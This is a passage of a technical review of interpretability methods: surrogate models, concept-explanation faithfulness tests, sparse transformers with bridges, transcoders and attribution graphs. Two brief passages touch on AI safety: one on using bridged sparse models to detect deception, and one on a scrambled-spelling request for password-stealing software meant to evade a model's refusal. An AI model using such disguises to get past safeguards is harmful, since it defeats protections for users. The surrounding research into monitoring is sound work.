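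The same problem appeared when Friedman and colleagues took larger models that had learned to complete Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The mismatch tended to be worse where the model had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, than where several nearby clues were enough. Even these models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But people often want explanations to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and in these tests a simpler model's high fidelity on familiar inputs was a poor guide to how well it would predict the original on unfamiliar ones.

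### What a close copy can leave out

A surrogate can also miss something important on familiar inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | $R^2$ on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
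| Linear model trained on the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The network was better than the ordinary linear model because it had learned patterns that no linear model can represent. Those patterns were part of the 8% of variation in its predictions that the surrogate missed. The surrogate did worse than the ordinary linear model, possibly because it also copied some of the network's systematic errors.

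A surrogate used only to describe the network doesn't need to predict costs well. But an insurer would presumably choose this network over a linear model for its extra accuracy. A customer given the linear explanation would learn only about behavior that a simpler model could have reproduced, and not about the behavior that justified using the network.

### Which surrogate is the reader supposed to use?

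Many explanations don't specify how to get from the explanation to the output. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) shows that this lets researchers choose a surrogate that makes an explanation look better than it is.

Some methods look for concepts in an image classifier after training, unlike concept bottleneck models, which build concepts in. Such a method finds directions in the network's internal vectors that seem to represent things like wheels or windows, and gives each direction an importance score for each class. A user might see that the network detected wheels and that wheels are important for "car". Testing whether this accounts for the output requires a surrogate, which is a rule for combining the concepts and their importance scores into a prediction.

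One existing test, from the method ICE, reconstructs the network's internal vector from the concepts and then runs the rest of the original network on it. Another, from the method ConceptSHAP, trains a small network with about a million weights to do the reconstruction. Nobody could do either calculation in their head. Neither test uses the importance scores shown to users, and both check only the predicted or correct class.

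Other researchers delete the concepts identified as important in an explanation and measure how much worse the classifier performs. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests as well. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb other concepts. It can also produce internal states unlike any that real images cause.

Their alternative, SURF, multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds up the results:

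$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}$$

where $c_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ for class $i$ is present in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance. This surrogate has nothing to train, so it can't make up for a bad explanation. They compare its outputs with the original's across all classes, using both the logits and the probabilities. The error in the probabilities is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

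averaged over the images. It ranges from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1.

Kumar and Ahuja checked the tests by scoring explanations whose quality they knew. The perfect explanation used the weights of the classifier's own final layer as concepts and importance scores. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and then the concepts too. A good test should give no error for the perfect explanation and large errors for the others.

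| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importance scores | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's test gave a perfect score to explanations with meaningless importance scores. ConceptSHAP's test rated random explanations far better than the perfect one. The network it trained as a surrogate had presumably learned to make the predictions from random concepts, so the good score reflected the surrogate's abilities rather than the quality of the explanation. SURF passed, but its perfect score in the first column was guaranteed because its formula has the same form as the layer it was copying.

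Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to score seven published methods, giving each five concepts per class. The table shows results for a network that recognises objects in photographs. "Same top class" is the share of images where the surrogate and the original ranked the same class first.

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
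| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The bottom three methods did about as badly as random explanations had in the earlier check. Five methods got the top class right most or nearly all of the time but were much worse at reproducing the rest of the output. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, predictions from the sparse autoencoder's explanations differed from the network's own estimates by an average of 3.67 years.

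Most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. The concepts for "car" may describe cars well but do little to explain why the network gave a photograph of a dog a low score for "car". A test that checks only the correct class can't detect this problem. Some methods also improve their reconstructions with a leftover term that users never see. Only MCD and HU-MCD kept improving as the number of concepts grew.

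Some of the error may come from SURF's assumption that readers multiply and add. The methods calculate importance differently, and a score from a sensitivity analysis need not be in the same units as a logit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the surrogates also ranked the classes in a very different order from the original, with a rank correlation of only 0.366 for the best method. The methods also failed on the easiest part of the network, since SURF applies only to the final layer, where the true calculation is already a weighted sum. Explanations of earlier layers need another test.

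Kumar and Ahuja are right that a separate explanation needs testing, and that the test must use what the reader sees. They also write that building the explanation into a model "eliminates the need for faithfulness checks", but the leakage in concept bottleneck models suggests that these checks are still needed.

### Surrogates that match everywhere

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) introduced the method mentioned earlier for replacing an ensemble of decision trees with a single tree that always gives the same output. Each tree in the ensemble makes a prediction by applying a series of tests, such as whether income is below $30,000, and the trees' predictions are then combined by a vote. Together, the thresholds in these tests divide the possible inputs into a finite number of boxes, and the ensemble's prediction is the same throughout each box. An algorithm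 can therefore search for the smallest tree that matches the ensemble in every box.

Even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble is NP-hard, but the search was feasible for ensembles of ten small trees on six datasets. The table gives the average number of leaves for three of the datasets and for all six, when the algorithm minimised the number of questions on the longest path through the tree.

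| Dataset | Original ensemble | Exact single tree | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 47 | 71 | 16 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 31 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 33 |

When the objective was instead to minimise the number of leaves, the average fell from 567 to 227, though a tree with hundreds of leaves is hardly a readable explanation. For the FICO data, this gave an exact tree with 39 leaves, fewer than the ensemble had.

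Much of this size comes from cases that never occur in the data. For example, an exact copy must reproduce the ensemble's prediction for a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned every question that had no training examples on one side. Average accuracy barely changed, falling from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the ensemble on inputs unlike the training data. An applicant with an unusual combination of characteristics might get an explanation that disagrees with the ensemble's decision.

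The unpruned tree correctly shows how any change to the applicant's details would affect the decision. But it doesn't reproduce the vote, so it can't show whether all ten trees agreed or split six to four. In one of their examples, the single tree starts with a question that none of the ensemble's trees starts with. These differences would matter to an engineer who wanted to know the effect of removing one of the ten trees. They matter less to a rejected applicant, and Rudin's argument implies that a bank could simply use the single tree to make its decisions.

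Neural networks are much harder to copy exactly. Vidal and colleagues note that methods for simplifying them mostly approximate the original and typically can't guarantee a match.

### A transparent twin for a transformer

Another option is to train a neural network that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each internal unit could therefore connect to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many units.

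They then looked for circuits, small sets of units and connections that can do a particular task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the fewest units that could do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. At the same level of performance on the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, transformer that predicted code equally well.

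The quotation mark circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes two values, one for whether a token contains an opening quotation mark and one for the mark's type. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single open bracket among 10. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This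 is strong evidence for the circuit, because it correctly predicted a failure on inputs that weren't used to find it.

The circuits explain much less than the whole model. Gao and colleagues examined three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because their circuits looked simple. The quotation mark circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Some of its units respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so their names may be accurate only for this task. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test, and they want stricter tests of the internal steps. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than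 in dense models.

There is no substitution gap as long as people use the sparse model itself. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect sparse models never to match the best dense ones. To explain a model that people use, a sparse model would therefore have to stand in for it.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues connected the two types of model with what they call bridges. They took a trained dense model and trained a sparse one alongside it, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder $e_i$, which translates the dense model's internal state $h_i$ into the sparse model's format, and a decoder $d_i$, which translates the sparse state $s_i$ back. Besides making these translations accurate, training pushes the models towards

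$$S_i\big(e_i(h_i)\big) \approx y \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_i\big(d_i(s_i)\big) \approx y$$

where $S_i$ and $D_i$ are the rest of the sparse and dense models from that point on, and $y$ is the dense model's normal output. In other words, either model should be able to take over halfway and finish the other's work.

This requires much more than copying outputs, because the two models must agree at every layer. But each training run switches between them only once, while a model with $L$ places to switch has $2^L$ possible combinations of dense and sparse layers, so small translation errors could build up over several switches. Even perfect bridges would match only the states between layers, and a sparse MLP could still compute the next state through different steps than the dense MLP.

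Gao and colleagues tested whether findings from the sparse model carry over to a four-layer dense model by changing one unit in the sparse model and using a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark, then changed the unit that represents the type of mark as if the string had begun with a single one. The dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. In the other test, they made the dense model's internal representation of the code "return True" resemble that of "while True", which should be followed by a colon. The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

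These results show that the dense model uses information about quotation marks and line types, and that the bridges can find some of it. They don't show that the dense model processes this information with the same circuit, because many different circuits would respond to the same change. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary, and two units picked by hand on two simple tasks can't show how often a finding would carry over.

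One proposal for saving computation is to train bridged sparse models only on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. Friedman and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about this. A sparse model fitted to known examples of deception might match the dense model on all of them and still differ from it on a form nobody thought to include.

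## What exactly does a transcoder guarantee?

OpenAI's sparse transformers are entire new networks, whereas a transcoder replaces one MLP and leaves the rest of the original model in place. Researchers then describe the computation in terms of the transcoder's features. On any single prompt, they can also make the altered model produce exactly the same output as the original. This match follows from how they build the altered model and would hold even with a useless transcoder, so it isn't strong evidence for the explanation.

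### Why MLPs are hard to read

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The numbers that the second matrix multiplies are the MLP's neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and most concepts involve many neurons, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

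Sparse autoencoders deal with part of this problem. They are small models that rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few more readable features, but they only describe the vector at one point in the network. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it can still involve too many neurons to follow. The traced effect also applies only to the input at hand. If a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature in one sentence, a researcher can't tell from that sentence whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

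A transcoder imitates what the MLP does to its input. If $x$ is the MLP's input, the transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines which inputs activate it. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is what it adds to the output. An MLP has the same general form, but a transcoder is usually much wider, and training keeps most of its features at zero on any given input.

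Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - T(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises differences from the MLP's output, and the second penalises feature activity. The second term makes the features easier to read, but it also means that an exact match does not give the lowest loss. Suppose a single feature with activation $z$ has to produce the number 5, and its decoder vector has a fixed length of 1. The loss is then $(5 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the transcoder with the lowest loss outputs 4.5.

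In return, connections between layers become simple. Along the residual stream, feature $i$ contributes

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of a later feature $j$, where $d_i$ is the first feature's decoder vector and $e_j$ is the second one's encoder vector. The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, but the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues used a similar product to find which tokens most directly activate a feature in a small model. For one feature the list included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so they could guess that it responds to Polish surnames without looking at any example text.

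The fixed product describes the transcoder's weights, not the MLP's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the product describes the original model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP, and that nobody has used a bound on the approximation error to bound the resulting error in the attributions. The paper adds that a large product doesn't show that one feature activates another, because the formula assumes that the later feature is already active.

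### Replacing every MLP

Dunefsky and colleagues train a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, instead use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $k$, the prediction for the MLP at layer $l$ is

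$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^{k}$$

This helps because models often strengthen the same piece of information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder represented them all with features in layer 1. The explanation is shorter, but it no longer follows the original model's order of steps.

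Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives the full replacement model. Attention still works normally, but each layer's input now contains the errors of the layers before it, and some of these inputs are unlike any in the transcoder's training data.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer language model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features. The full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. To exclude easy cases, they tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text could well be higher. Still, a replacement model whose top prediction differs from the original's half the time on harder tokens can't support a general claim of faithfulness.

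### Building a stand-in for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they want to explain:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder, and add a constant equal to the difference between the MLP's recorded output and the transcoder's prediction.
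3. Freeze the attention patterns, so that each position always takes the same proportions of information from the same earlier positions.
4. Freeze the normalisation steps, so that each always divides by the recorded number.

The only nonlinear step left is the one that determines whether each feature is active. Before that step, the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum, apart from fixed biases:

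$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The sum covers earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the error constants. For a feature that writes to a single layer, the weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

where $J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each number at one place in the network changes when someone nudges each number at another. Because of the freezing, $J$ is constant for the prompt. For a cross-layer feature, the weight adds up one such product for each layer it writes to.

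An attribution graph shows these sums as a diagram. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate next tokens, and each edge has the value $a_s w_{s \to t}$. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote that word's first letter, and those features promote "DAG".

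A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes and edges. They also group similar features by hand and name the groups. The typical result has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

### Why the match is certain

On the recorded prompt, the first MLP's replacement receives the same input as the MLP itself. The researchers calculated the error constant as the MLP's output minus the transcoder's prediction, so adding the constant to the prediction gives the MLP's exact output. The next layer therefore also receives the same input as before, and so on up to the final logits. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder. A transcoder that had random weights or always output zero would also match perfectly, because the error constants would correct any error in its predictions.

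Suppose, for example, that an MLP computes $x^2$ and its transcoder computes $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$. On a prompt where $x = 3$, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so the error constant is 3. The table shows what happens when the input changes but the constant stays at 3.

| Input | Original, $x^2$ | Transcoder alone | Stand-in, with 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
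| 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

At $x = 2$ the transcoder happens to be right by itself, and the constant from the other prompt makes the stand-in wrong.

The stand-in also responds incorrectly to small changes near $x = 3$, because its slope there is 2 while the original's is 6. The local replacement model is only guaranteed to match the original's value at the chosen point. Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of it to a Taylor approximation is too generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the slope, so it would give 9.6 at $x = 3.1$. The edges of an attribution graph depend on these slopes, so they can be wrong even though the output is exactly right.

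Researchers are guaranteed an exact account of how the local replacement model reaches its output. They are also guaranteed that it agrees with the original model on one prompt, as long as nothing changes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) write in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the local replacement model "behaves identically to the original model, but only on the given input".

They therefore use graphs to form hypotheses, which they then test on the original model. In one case, they gave models from the Qwen-3 family the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The graph for the 14-billion-parameter model contained features for "accountant" that promoted the word "an", which suggested that the model had already selected the noun. Removing such features from the original model's MLP outputs made "an" less likely in examples like this one. Multiplying them by five made "an"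 more likely in cases where a model had wrongly given "a" a higher probability, while multiplying random features did not help. These interventions, rather than the exact match, are good evidence that the original model uses these features.

### How closely the stand-in follows the original

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph goes through readable features rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that someone can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. On one example, a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", they were:

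| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is lower because errors build up along a path. If 20% of the input to every node came from errors, 80% of the influence would remain after one step, 64% after two and 33% after five. Cross-layer transcoders tend to produce shorter paths, which probably explains most of their advantage here.

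Both scores describe the stand-in's own computation. In the $x^2$ example, a stand-in built at $x = 2$ would need no error constant and would get perfect scores, even though its slope would be 2 and the original's would be 4. The scores also use the absolute values of the edges, so they don't show whether large contributions cancel out.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs with the original model by removing every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measuring how much each later feature changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graphs predicted, where 1 would mean identical orderings. This is encouraging, but part of the agreement is nearly automatic because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same fixed weights that the graph uses. They acknowledge that the informative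 part of such tests is whether the graph correctly predicts knock-on effects, but the 0.72 covers both direct and knock-on effects.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the internal values of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each layer, and were much larger in the size of the effects than in their direction. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test even though they reproduced the original's outputs better, so matching outputs better doesn't guarantee better predictions about interventions.

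The tests of individual graphs were more successful but less demanding. On the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. This answer has the approximate size of the original sum and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

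To get clear effects, they often had to push features to negative values instead of just switching them off, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect. These tests support the graphs' general layout more than the exact values on their edges.

### Agreement figures from 2026

Similar-looking figures in more recent papers range from 46% to 98.7%, mostly because they measure different things.

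In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models extract facts from conversations, update a memory store and answer questions from it. They tested 50 prompts for each of the three stages. The replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time (148 of 150 prompts) for the smallest and largest models, and 97.3% of the time for the two in between.

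The prompts explain part of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out confident predictions. Mao and colleagues used a fixed template for each stage, ending in formatted text that strongly constrains what comes next. At the update stage, for example, the model has to choose one of four commands: add, update, delete or none.

The transcoders themselves are not an obvious explanation. Mao and colleagues used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features per layer, or about 4.6 million in total for the smallest model. Ameisen and colleagues used more features and found that cross-layer transcoders matched outputs better than per-layer ones.

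The error constants may matter more. Mao and colleagues do not say whether the model in this test included them. If it did, near-perfect agreement was certain, and rounding in low-precision arithmetic could explain the few mismatches. The predicted probabilities were also almost identical, which would be surprising if nothing corrected the errors from dozens of layers.

They found no sign of circuits for extracting facts or answering questions in the smallest model, and they cite the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That reasoning works only if the test left out the error constants, because even a very bad transcoder would match if they were included.

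*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies FLUX.1, a model that turns random noise into an image over several steps. The paper's local replacement model also matches FLUX.1 exactly on one input by construction, and it includes a correction for rounding differences in attention. However, the case studies used transcoders in only 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks, and each graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one step rather than the whole image.

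On the image side of the network, readable features accounted for 46% of the target feature's input, errors for 30% and the model's starting data for 12%. Most of the rest was lost when the researchers simplified the graphs. On the text side, readable features accounted for 84%. The table shows why these percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Source | Stand-in | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
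| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs replaced, no error constants | Same next token, on less confident predictions in varied text | 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | All MLPs replaced, error constants unspecified | Same next token, after fixed templates | 97.3–98.7% |
| Mazur and colleagues | Some MLPs replaced, with error constants | Share of one image feature's input from readable features | 46% |

Interventions again provide better evidence than these shares. FLUX.1 tends to draw stop signs red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three related features from its graph, and across eight such prompts the requested colour appeared in 82.1% of images, up from 36.2%. When they instead chose the three extra features because they tended to be active at the same time as the red one, the figure was 76.7%, which was not significantly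 different. The graph had a clearer advantage in preserving the object, which was ruined in 13.8% of images when the extra features came from the graph and 21.7% when they were chosen by co-activity.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attention determines which earlier positions the model takes information from and what it copies from them. Researchers who freeze the attention patterns can trace what the model copies, but not why it copies from those positions.

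Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph correctly shows information going from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it leaves out the likely reason the model attended to that word, which is that it also came after "Aunt". This kind of pattern completion is called induction. If the final "Aunt" were changed to "Uncle", the original model might attend elsewhere, but the stand-in would still copy from "Sally".

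Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When the model correctly answers "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter B from the list of options, but not how it knew that B was correct. Further work turned up features that respond to correct answers and affect the result, but these were missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

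The validation tests don't cover this gap, because the researchers also froze attention in the original model when comparing the effects of interventions. The correlation of 0.72 and the similarity of 0.8 measure how well the stand-in predicts a partly frozen version of the original. In normal use, changing a feature could also change which tokens the model attends to.

### Missing features and error nodes

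Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote "can't answer" responses, and other features suppress them when the prompt contains a familiar name. To explain why the model produced a made-up answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues can add such features to a graph, but only if they already suspect which ones are relevant.

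The names researchers give to nodes can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they named features from example texts alone, even for addition, where researchers can check a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. For example, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for less clear-cut subjects, such as refusals.

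Error nodes are the most visible gap. They contribute to later features and to the output, but they have no inputs and no readable meaning, so any path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software in which scrambled spelling disguised the key words, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words in the graph was an error node, so they couldn't trace which parts of the request had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training, and the same is likely true of many other attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The local replacement model still reproduced the refusal exactly, because the error constants supplied what the features missed.

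## Can a transcoder give the right outputs by the wrong steps?

A transcoder can predict its MLP's output almost perfectly and still compute it in a different way. Training a transcoder to make fewer mistakes can therefore reduce the errors that a local replacement model's error constants hide, without making the transcoder compute the output the way the MLP does.

This risk is greater for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder's features only have to describe what a vector contains, while a transcoder's features also have to describe how the MLP produced it. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) calls this a radical change whose importance was easy to miss when researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere switched to transcoders in 2024.

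### Memorising an input

Olah's example is a one-layer model that takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It can do this exactly with two neurons for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each number. Olah then made a single input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear over and over, until it was 5% of the training data. To process $p$ in the original's way, the transcoder needs three active features, one for each 1. Training penalises active features, though, and a single feature can do the whole job by recognising $p$ and writing out $p$:

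$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The transcoder learned such a feature. It also changed its features for the first three numbers so that they no longer activated on $p$. The original model does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder had memorised something the original had not.

This memorisation requires both a repeated input and a penalty on active features. When Olah varied the two, the amount of memorisation depended on their product. Transcoders for language models probably meet both conditions, since text from the internet is full of repeated passages. Language models memorise text too, so a memorising feature may be faithful to the model, but a researcher can't tell from the outputs whether the model or the transcoder did the memorising.

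To see what goes wrong, suppose $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$, and the memorising feature is the only active one. The table shows the first three numbers.

| Input | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The transcoder gets $p$ exactly right. But lowering the first input lowers all three of the transcoder's outputs, whereas in the original each output depends only on the corresponding input. Someone who explained the original by reading the transcoder would get these dependencies wrong.

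Training each transcoder to match its own layer limits how far the steps can diverge. Olah compares this to sorting. Two programs can sort the same list in very different ways, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same program. For a transcoder, though, a "step" is a whole MLP layer, which may have thousands of neurons working at once. Several sets of features can produce the same output within that layer, and the penalty on active features favours the smallest set.

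Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The note shows that a transcoder can give the right outputs by the wrong steps, but it doesn't show how often this happens in transcoders for language models.

### Two steps turned into one

A cross-layer transcoder can diverge from the model's own steps in more ways, because its features can also write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows that such a transcoder can skip a step.

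The researchers built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \qquad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are the same, both are 0. The second layer has one neuron, which combines these results:

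$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

It equals 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty, none of its second-layer features were active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. An ordinary per-layer transcoder, whose features can't write to later layers, learned the correct two steps.

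Suppose that $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, so that $e$, $g$ and $i$ all equal 1. Setting $e$ to 0 between the two layers changes the original network's answer to $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$. The transcoder's answer stays at 1, because the transcoder computes it directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ without using $e$. The researchers confirmed that cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network.

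A shallow network can often imitate a deeper one, but it usually needs many more units. In a cross-layer transcoder, the sparsity penalty only weakly discourages this shortcut. The usual penalty joins all the vectors that a feature writes into one long vector and grows with its length. Suppose a first-layer feature already writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer. Writing another of length 1 to the next layer raises the total length from 1 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, adding 0.41 to the penalty. A separate second-layer feature with the same activation would add 1. Over $N$ layers, the penalty is $\sqrt{N}$ for one feature and $N$ for separate features. Versions that only limit how many features are active don't penalize writing to extra layers.

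Cross-layer transcoders were designed to shorten explanations when several layers only strengthen the same information, as in the chain of Copenhagen features in the previous section. A skipped step can look the same, because in both cases an early feature writes to many later layers. To tell them apart, the researchers suggest blocking what one layer passes to the next in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layers only reinforce what an earlier one wrote, and break if they transform it into something new.

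### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a full language model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs that a transcoder had the steps wrong. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had a similar number in every layer. They also compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In graphs from the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the predicted token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily across the layers.

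The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. The MIT License, which accompanies a lot of free software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell", the cross-layer graph suggests that it has simply memorised the phrase. The per-layer graph shows two groups of features working together, one promoting forms of the word "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in general. On that account, the model uses its ordinary knowledge of grammar and adds a small memorised correction.

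The present-tense features became active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features.

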